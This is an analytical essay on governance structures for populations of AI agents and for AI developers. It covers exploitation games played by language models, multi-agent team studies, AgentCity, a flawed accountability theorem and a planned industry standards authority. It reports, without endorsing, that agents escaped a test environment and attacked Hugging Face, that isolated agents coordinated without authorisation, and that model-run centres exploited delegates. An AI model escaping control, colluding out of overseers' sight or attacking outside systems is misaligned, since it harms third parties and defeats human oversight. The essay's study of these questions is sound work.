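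Independent centres also have less reason to prevent harm that spreads beyond their borders. Ostrom and colleagues give the example of air pollution. A town that makes its factories install filters pays for cleaner air that its neighbours share, and its factories must then compete with dirtier ones next door. Each town therefore excuses its inaction by pointing to the others. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but could not control the area that produced it. Counties took over the task, and the state later became increasingly involved. When towns benefit unequally from a common service, Ostrom and colleagues call for a governmental mechanism that covers the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary. So even the theorists who introduced polycentric government wanted something like a common authority for such spillovers.

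Cox and colleagues are similarly cautious. They think it plausible that several of the principles, such as cheap ways to settle disputes, would also help at larger scales. But they studied only communities, and they don't claim that communities can solve large environmental problems by themselves.

### How large a group can keep its centre honest

Several small centres may also be easier to hold to account than one large one. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, a preprint from October, turn this idea into a model. Agents can act alone or form groups. In each group one member, the centre, decides for the others, its delegates. A group of m members, including the centre, pays a cost K(m) in every round and divides it equally, so the cost per member is

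c(m) = K(m)/m

A delegate also loses ℓ in every round by giving up control of its own decisions. If the centre treats it fairly, joining pays when the delegate saves at least that much:

c(1) − c(m) ≥ ℓ

Suppose the group's cost is a fixed amount κ whatever its size, like the rent for a shared office. Then c(m) = κ/m and the condition becomes κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, which gives

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

In the paper's simulations κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.6, so m must be at least 2.5, and the smallest group worth joining has three members.

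The maximum size comes from the centre's temptation to exploit a delegate, which moves an amount d from the delegate to the centre in each round. Nobody can leave during an epoch of L rounds. When the epoch ends, an exploited delegate notices and leaves with probability α. After every round the game continues with probability δ, so later payoffs count for slightly less. By exploiting one delegate for a whole epoch, the centre expects to gain

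d + dδ + … + dδᴸ⁻¹ = d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)

If the delegate leaves and nobody replaces it, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The difference is κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round, so the centre expects to lose

αδᴸ × κ/(m(m − 1)) ÷ (1 − δ)

The threat of exit deters the centre if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/(d(1 − δᴸ))

With d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1, the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven passes the test, since 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not, since 8 × 7 = 56. The table shows how the incentives change with group size. The centre gains 1.96 from exploiting one delegate, whatever the size of the group.

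| Members | Cost per member | Delegate's gain per round over acting alone, if treated fairly | Centre's expected loss if one delegate leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | −0.100 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.257 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.367 | 0.11 |

Each member of a larger group carries a smaller burden but also matters less to the centre. By the same calculation, the centre of a group of 30 would do best to exploit 23 of its 29 delegates, let them leave, and treat the other six fairly. With seven members left, the centre would lose more from another departure than it could take from the departing member.

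If all of the n agents are to belong to groups of acceptable size, the number of centres q must satisfy

n/m_max ≤ q ≤ n/m_min

Thirty agents therefore need at least five centres, because four groups of seven hold only 28, and can have at most ten, because eleven groups of three would need 33. The limits are sensitive to the parameters. If delegates could leave after every round, the maximum group size would rise from 7 to 16, and if they had to stay for 20 rounds, it would fall to 3. If a delegate lost 0.9 instead of 0.6 by giving up control, joining would be worthwhile only in groups of ten or more, so no group would be both large enough to be worth joining and small enough to restrain its centre.

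The maximum also assumes that a delegate can only leave on its own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal sanctions, a centre's reputation or collective exit could restrain the centre of a larger group. If all the delegates leave at the end of any epoch in which the centre has exploited even one of them, much as de Figueiredo and Weingast's four states resist together, the centre's best deviation is to exploit everyone. It then gains m − 1 times as much as before, but bears the whole of κ instead of κ/m in every later round. The condition becomes m ≤ 48.5, so one centre could serve all 30 agents without exploiting them. This would work only if each delegate knew how the centre treats the others.

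### Thirty agents over twenty epochs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game. GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study, controlled all 30 agents in each of ten runs. The runs were divided into five pairs, and both runs in a pair used the same random draws. In one run of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre for all the others. In the other, all the agents began free, one volunteer became a centre, and the rest chose whether to join it. From then on, both runs followed the same rules. At the end of each epoch, exploited delegates had to leave, centres could resign, other delegates could quit, and free agents could volunteer as centres or choose a group to join. Each run lasted 20 epochs of five rounds.

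Every agent received instructions to maximise its own total payoff, with exploitation labelled neutrally as "alternative treatment". The results therefore show how Luna plays when asked to be selfish, and are poor evidence of how it would otherwise treat agents in its care.

| | One centre at the start | All agents free at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agent-rounds in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
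| Share of delegate-rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the surplus | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the surplus | −4.4% | 8.1% |

An epoch counts as polycentric if it has at least two groups of three to seven members. By this measure, 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric, and every run had at least eight such epochs. But the measure is lenient, because an epoch can qualify even when most agents are alone, in pairs or in a group that is too large. It also doesn't capture how the centres behaved. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of three to seven. The groups were also unstable. Low costs drew agents into larger groups, some of which grew to 14 members, and then exploitation drove them out again.

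After the free start, delegates were exploited in 42.2 per cent of delegate-rounds, where a delegate-round is one delegate's experience of one round. The surplus is the agents' total gain over acting alone. Centres can take more than all of it, because an exploited delegate is always worse off than if it acted alone. It loses 0.6 by giving up control and 0.4 to the centre, which together equal the full cost of acting alone, and it also pays its share of the group's cost. In a group of five, the delegates together just break even when the centre exploits half of them. Delegates collectively lost in four of the five runs that began with one centre and gained in all five of the others.

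The free start thus appears to have been better for delegates, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five pairs of runs and no significance tests. The difference may also depend on details of the game, such as the rule that at most one new centre could appear after each epoch.

### Delegates whom a centre can replace

Exploitation was common in these runs, even in groups small enough for the threat of exit to work. Every exploited delegate noticed and left, which should have made the threat as strong as the theory allows. The main reason is probably that the formula assumes nobody replaces a delegate who leaves, whereas in the simulations new members could arrive at once. Former members could not return immediately, but before each later choice of group they had a 50% chance of regaining the option to return. Agents could see how large each group was but not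 how its centre had treated others, so a centre that had exploited its members could still attract new ones.

The formula can be adjusted for this. Suppose that a replacement arrives one epoch after the exploited delegate leaves. The centre then bears the higher cost for only L rounds instead of the rest of the game, and the condition shrinks to

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ/d

The right-hand side is now about 2.4, so exit restrains the centre only in a group of two. But joining is worthwhile only in groups of three or more, so no size meets both conditions. A trade association that can easily recruit new members, for example, would lose little from a single resignation, however justified.

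The second model, GPT-6 Sol, is larger than Luna, and its decisions seem to have depended more on replacement. The researchers gave Sol the decisions Luna had faced after the start of each run, with the same histories but without Luna's answers. The table shows how often each model volunteered to be a centre and how often, as a centre, it began exploiting at least one more delegate.

| | Luna | Sol |
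|---|---|---|
| Volunteered (4,551 decisions) | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began new exploitation (1,988 decisions) | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| In groups of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| In larger groups | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Both models nearly always volunteered to be in charge, so volunteering is a poor guide to how a model will use power. Luna's overall rate of exploitation is higher than its rate in either range of group sizes, so its rate must have been highest in groups of two. A centre has more to lose from an exit in a pair than in a larger group, but the delegate in a pair would be better off alone anyway, and a centre that expects it to leave soon has little reason to treat it well.

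In 440 cases Sol began new exploitation and Luna did not. The researchers sorted the models' written explanations for these cases by theme. Luna's were mostly about the higher costs that would follow if delegates left (67 per cent of the weight, against 3 per cent for Sol), while Sol's were mostly about turnover and the members it would keep or gain (64.5 per cent, against 15 per cent for Luna). This suggests that Sol took better account of the weakness in the threat of exit. But a model's explanation need not be the cause of its choice, and Sol was also more likely than Luna to begin new exploitation in the second to fourth rounds of an epoch, when a centre gains less than by starting in the first. Sol's choices had no effect on the runs, so the comparison can't show what a population of Sol agents would do to each other.

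### Many centres, one model

Competition between centres protects members only if some centres behave better than others. Suppose a delegate can choose among five centres, each with a 30 per cent chance of exploiting its members. If the centres decide independently, the chance that all five are exploitative is about 0.2 per cent. If they always decide alike, that chance is 30 per cent, and switching centres doesn't help.

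Centres run by one AI model could easily be alike in this way. Because they share their training, they may respond to the same situation with the same choice or the same mistake, a problem that goes well beyond exploitation. Town governments also copy each other, but different people run them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish structural polycentricity, where authority is spread over several centres, from behavioural diversity, where the centres act differently in comparable situations. They cite earlier research that found that single models gave repetitive answers to open-ended prompts and that different models gave similar ones. That research did not cover strategic choices like these.

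The paper's experiment doesn't show whether Luna's centres behaved alike, because each had a different history and faced different situations. Luna and Sol made the same choice about whether to begin new exploitation in 66 per cent of the matched cases. Given their rates of exploitation, they would have agreed in 53 per cent of cases if their choices were unrelated, so using different models seems to bring some diversity, though not full independence. Judging how much would also require knowing how often Luna makes the same choice when it faces the same decision twice.

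## One authority over a population of AI agents

Each of the thirty agents that GPT-6 Luna played pursued its own payoff, but a company that runs thirty agents usually wants them all to serve the company. It writes their instructions, can read their messages and can switch them off, so it already has authority over them and only has to decide how to organise their work. If the agents belong to thirty different companies, no one starts with that authority, and the owners have to create it.

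*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance one can count on among the agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's agents process its claims |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | Companies' agents trade in a shared marketplace |
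| Open | No central authority exists | Agents deal with strangers' agents on the internet |

In the first tier, the organisation can impose controls on every agent. In the second tier, it depends on what the other members have agreed to, and in the third, on public infrastructure that it doesn't run. Reid and colleagues place polycentric governance in the open tier because they expect any governance that emerges there to have several centres. But an open environment without common rules isn't polycentric in Vincent Ostrom's sense.

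The framework leaves out failures caused by a human owner breaking the agreed rules, which is a serious omission for the federated tier. The thirteen American states had agreed to pay Congress but mostly didn't. Ownership doesn't guarantee control either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had organised joint action without an appointed authority.

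### One owner, several agents

An owner can give a job to one agent or divide it among several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The table gives figures from a 2026 revision of the paper. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
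|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator, itself an AI agent, assigns tasks to the others, checks their results and combines them | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | All the agents debate with one another to reach a consensus | 26.1 | 7.8 |
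| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs workers who can also talk to each other | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six sets of tasks and ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so a team had to use part of its budget for messages. The next table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

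| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

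An orchestrator raised the success rate in financial analysis to 63.1 per cent but lowered it in Minecraft to 28.2 per cent. Decentralised teams did best at web research and office tasks, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent.

Records of individual runs help explain the contrast. In financial analysis, one worker can study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. Messages about these assignments used up budget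 that the team needed for the work itself.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set for software fixing and command-line work, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. They call it their most robust finding because one term in their regression passes stricter tests, but that term shows only that success is higher on tasks that a single agent does well. The term that measures whether a team's advantage shrinks as the single agent improves doesn't pass those tests. The single agent's success rate is also a poor guide by itself, since an orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis but did harm on command-line tasks, even though the rate was almost the same for both.

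The revised paper defines error amplification as a "trace-level" measure, which uses the tokens in the record of each run to estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are therefore not ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. A single agent fails at more than half of these tasks on average, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies more than that between tasks. From the success rates above, it is about 1.9 for independent agents in Minecraft and 0.6 for an orchestrator in financial analysis. The trace-level measure had no significant effect of its own on success once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

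An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents in centralised teams overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for single agents. But the workers' quality mattered more than the orchestrator's. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, whichever company's models they used.

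None of the teams had more than nine agents, which is far from a population. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, nearly 22 times as many as one agent needs. The curve is an extrapolation, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, an owner with hundreds of agents would probably have to split them into groups that seldom communicate, instead of running them as one large team.

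### Do copies of one model count as many units?

An autonomous unit needs its own goals as well as the power to act. Eleven copies of a model that follow one owner's instructions share one set of goals, as far as the owner can ensure it. They therefore need no rule for combining their preferences, and giving each copy a vote on the company's goals would count the owner eleven times. If eleven owners give the copies different instructions, there are eleven sets of goals to represent, even though the model is the same.

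A company may still ask eleven copies a question of fact and follow the majority. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, this improves on a single answer if the copies err independently and each is right more often than wrong. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. This is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for every k from six to eleven, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies from eleven. If the copies always answer alike, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

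Copies of a model fit neither case exactly. Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, but the same questions are hard for both. If each copy is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 30 per cent on the other half, it is still right 60 per cent of the time overall.

| How the voters err | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
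|---|---|---|
| Independently | 75% | 98% |
| Always alike | 60% | 60% |
| Independently on each question, but with the same hard questions | 54% | 50% |

In the last row, the majority of eleven is almost always right about the easy questions but right only 8 per cent of the time about the hard ones, so it does worse than a single copy. Adding copies makes it worse still, because a vote among copies tends to select the answer the model gives most often, and when that answer is wrong, a larger vote is more likely to select it.

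Using different models helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, the figure would be about 33 per cent. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results come from older models answering test questions, so they don't measure the correlation for today's agents on long tasks, but they are a good reason not to assume that agents' errors are independent.

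Kim, Gu and colleagues also tried mixing models in web research. Decentralised mixed teams did 2 percentage points better than teams using only the stronger model, and centralised mixed teams did 12.6 points worse. They attribute most of the small gain to the stronger model. Theory gives one reason why weaker partners may add little. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time then outweighs five who are right 60 per cent of the time, so a group of these six should follow the best voter.

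Shared errors also limit how well an orchestrator can check its workers. If they all run on the same model, the orchestrator may accept a false claim for the same reason that a worker made it. An owner who wants a reliable check needs one that doesn't share the model's errors, such as a calculation, a test of the finished program, or a person who knows the subject.

### A constitution for agents with different owners

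In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an authority over agents whose owners may not know or trust each other. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it separates three powers. The agents legislate by writing smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that carry out their own terms. Software executes the contracts, and humans judge disputes. Anyone can read the contracts, even though the agents' reasoning is hard to inspect.

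The agents' contracts divide a large project into tasks with budgets, deadlines and quality standards. A proposal needs five sponsors. After up to three rounds of discussion, the agents rank the proposals, and the vote counts if at least 60 per cent of them take part. The proposal with the best record in head-to-head votes wins, and a tie goes to the one whose worst defeat is narrowest. This method selects any option that beats all the others, but it can't resolve every cycle. The nine developers' options would still be tied after both steps, because all the majorities in their cycle were the same size. Ruan and Zhang accept that agents can vote strategically under their rule, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies, and aim only to make manipulation difficult.

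Every agent has one vote, so an owner with fifty agents has fifty votes. Each agent must put down a deposit, which makes this costly but doesn't stop a rich owner. The system also checks for agents whose rankings are suspiciously alike and can delay a proposal when such a bloc holds the decisive votes. But copies of one model might agree without any collusion between their owners. Chance can also produce a false alarm when there are few proposals. Five proposals allow only 120 rankings, and if 200 agents ranked them at random, about three of those rankings would each attract five or more agents. Longer ballots would remove these chance matches but not the ones caused by a shared model.

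Once a contract is in force, agents bid for its tasks. By default, a bid's score is

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

where reputation and fit with the task both run from 0 to 1. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect fit that asks for 80 per cent of the budget scores 0.62. One with a reputation of 0.5 and the same fit that asks for 40 per cent scores 0.54 and loses, although it is half the price. Good work raises an agent's reputation and bad work lowers it.

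A panel of humans can freeze agents, punish their owners and amend the constitution. The main punishment is taking the owner's deposit, which deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If the system catches half of all cheats and takes the whole of a $1,000 deposit, cheating costs $500 on average, so an agent that gains $600 by cheating still profits on average. Deposits therefore have to grow with the damage an agent could do, which will keep small owners out of the most valuable work.

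Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent is accountable to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole population will act as people intend "without top-down rules". But accountability to owners alone doesn't guarantee this. Agents that faithfully served the four states with a common defence would all withhold their states' contributions, unless an authority changed the incentives with fines or deposits.

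AgentCity has such rules, but humans write the constitution and the voting procedure, and the agents can't change either. Four other agents, supplied with the system, register members, run the debates, check the process and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that all four are trustworthy. Before any of this starts, owners with different interests must accept one constitution, which is the hardest step for a coordinating authority. Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for the open internet, but owners who register their agents are joining a federated arrangement whose rules don't bind anyone outside it.

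The April 2026 paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. A pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed only that the test was feasible. The main experiment will run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the full constitution, and a second will use up to 1,000 agents. Ruan and Zhang have stated in advance that it would count against their design if agents completed fewer than half of the project's ten stages under the full constitution, or more than 60 per cent without rules. But a program with fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so success would not show that a human panel could keep up with a thousand agents or judge them consistently.

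### Can anyone answer for what the agents do together?

AgentCity holds owners responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they could have foreseen it. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents have no acceptable way to divide responsibility among their members. In their example, a system moves ventilators between hospital patients against the physicians' protocol. If a patient dies, the physician didn't make the decision and the developer couldn't have foreseen it.

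They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and require four things of the division.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members whose actions affected the outcome have a share |
| Foreseeability bound | No member's share is larger than the probability it could give the outcome when it acted |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum |
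| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other, directly or through others. It assumes that the loop settles into a stable state, that members can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it, and that each AI agent acts partly as a human would direct and partly on its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its action that falls outside human approval by the fraction of its belief that is independent of its supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop.

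The proof has three steps.

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and no member can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so in a loop of c members the shares add up to at most c(1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/c.

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a trading firm, the smallest loop has three members, so the limit on the agents' autonomy is about 0.667. The agents start with an autonomy of 0.621. If it rises to 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth of it belonging to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga call the limit the accountability horizon. They say that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below it, and that audits and transparency can't help above it unless they reduce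 the agents' autonomy.

The first step of the proof is wrong. Suppose that only the three members of the loop affect whether the firm loses money today. The limit then applies both to a loss and to no loss. With Λ at 0.7, each member could assign a probability of at most 0.3 to either outcome, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The mistake is to treat ignorance of the other agents as if it made an outcome improbable. Someone who knows nothing about them can still predict an event that happens on 95 days out of 100. A related bound in the paper's appendix includes how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the main proof leaves this out.

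The axioms also conflict in cases without AI. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing that there is a 30 per cent chance of a crash, and crashes. Nobody else contributed, so completeness gives him all of the responsibility, while the foreseeability bound gives him no more than 30 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that groups without loops that include an autonomous agent can always divide responsibility acceptably, but this case has no loop and no autonomous agent. In arguing that an acceptable division exists below the horizon, they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, whereas here the only member's probability is 0.3.

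Most people would hold the driver fully responsible because he should have seen the risk, even though a crash was unlikely. The foreseeability bound is meant to reflect the legal idea that liability should match the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. But that probability is judged after the event, and it can be close to 1 even for a harm that was improbable beforehand.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random groups by computer and found no exception to the theorem. They calculated each group's unassigned responsibility from the theorem's own formula, so the test could not have revealed an error in the proof. They acknowledge that the test checks only the model's internal consistency and provides no evidence about deployed systems.

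The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that accountability becomes impossible at some calculable level of autonomy. The hospital example is still a problem, but people can deal with part of it by deciding in advance who will answer for the harm. Courts already hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an injury they caused together, which avoids dividing it into shares. AgentCity's rule that owners pay works in a similar way, as does List's proposal that someone take on liability before an autonomous system goes into use. Such rules ensure that somebody compensates the victim and has a reason to be careful. But an owner who can't predict how an agent will behave among thousands of others may be able to do little except buy insurance or keep the agent out.

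## A common authority for AI developers

An AI company that can't fully predict its own agents has a reason to care how well its competitors control theirs. In 2026, several of the largest developers tried to set up a common body to write safety standards for all of them. By December it had a provisional name and a list of tasks, but it had apparently not opened.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

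The idea came from outside the companies. In April a contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposed that the AI industry regulate itself under federal supervision. The proposal was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules in June. Google's framework used the FINRA structure.

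Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave the idea much more weight with an essay on 14 July. He proposed an American-led body, under federal supervision and funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Within a week, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support for the plan.

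The White House was by then reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop and which got as far as a draft executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese news article, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government did anything more.

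In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He argued that AI systems were already speeding up the development of their successors, and cited an incident in July when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies, then coordination among countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the essay.

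The three companies had already been discussing a standards body, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first details, citing people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

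On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that a meeting on 3 December set deadlines for it. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date. The accord does not create a coordinating authority, because each company is responsible for controlling itself and no common body makes decisions for them.

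The Standards Authority would be closer to a common authority, but in early December it was still a plan, and none of its three founders appears to have announced a launch. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On 4 December he backed AI principles that King Charles III presented to technology companies in London, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

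### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, watches for insider trading and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Brokers obey it because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong. A firm would lose most of its business if FINRA expelled it, so members have a strong reason to pay fines and hand over records.

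The federal government also supervises FINRA through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot legally expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA's predecessor gained this power in stages. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form an association that could forbid its members to give non-member brokers better prices than they gave the general public. Firms that stayed out lost their trade discounts, so most joined. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. The AI developers could hope to form a private body first and get legal backing later, but the brokers' association had a statute behind it from the start, even while membership was voluntary.

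| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None reported |
| Supervisor | SEC | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary, with rules undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Access to records | Can demand documents and testimony | Not set out |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Not set out |

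The founders have therefore copied FINRA's structure without the law that makes firms obey it. Hassabis's July proposal was closer to FINRA because it included a federal supervisor. Without one, a member that rejects a decision risks its reputation and perhaps some customers, so Hamilton would probably have called this arrangement a league.

### Who should oversee the developers?

The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies have the experts and computing power that serious testing requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, already tests models. But some people in the industry think it lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest ones properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). An industry body could also revise a test in weeks, without waiting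 for Congress.

Amodei has also called for legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. The same month, Anthropic published a framework for federal rules, and by November it had shown a draft bill to members of Congress. The framework covers developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require these companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review the companies regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

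To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. This power is narrow, but no private body could give it to itself. A statute and a standards body are also compatible, since FINRA depends on both, and Anthropic supports both.

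Zuckerberg argues that each company should make sure its own products are safe, and that no public or private body should govern the whole industry. Meta's signature on the White House accord is consistent with this, because the accord works company by company. The advantages of his position are that a company knows its own models best, and that a mistake in one company's tests isn't repeated in everyone's. But it works badly when the harm falls on others. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Making OpenAI pay for the damage would give it a reason to be more careful, as long as the damage was small enough for a company to afford.

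Other critics accept the need for common rules but distrust the companies that would write them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If the required tests cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's framework does, removes most of this burden, but a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from a powerful one that somebody else has published.

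Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The industry already has a safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public worries about a risk. The new authority would have to do something the forum does not, and its founders reportedly want it to be better able to put standards into practice and take part in testing.

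### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could violate it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation.

Good intentions are a weak defence under the Sherman Act. A society of American engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers who say that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They could answer that they would compete as hard as before and only test their products first.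 That answer is convincing if they agree on a common test, but much less so if they agree to limit how large a model anyone may train.

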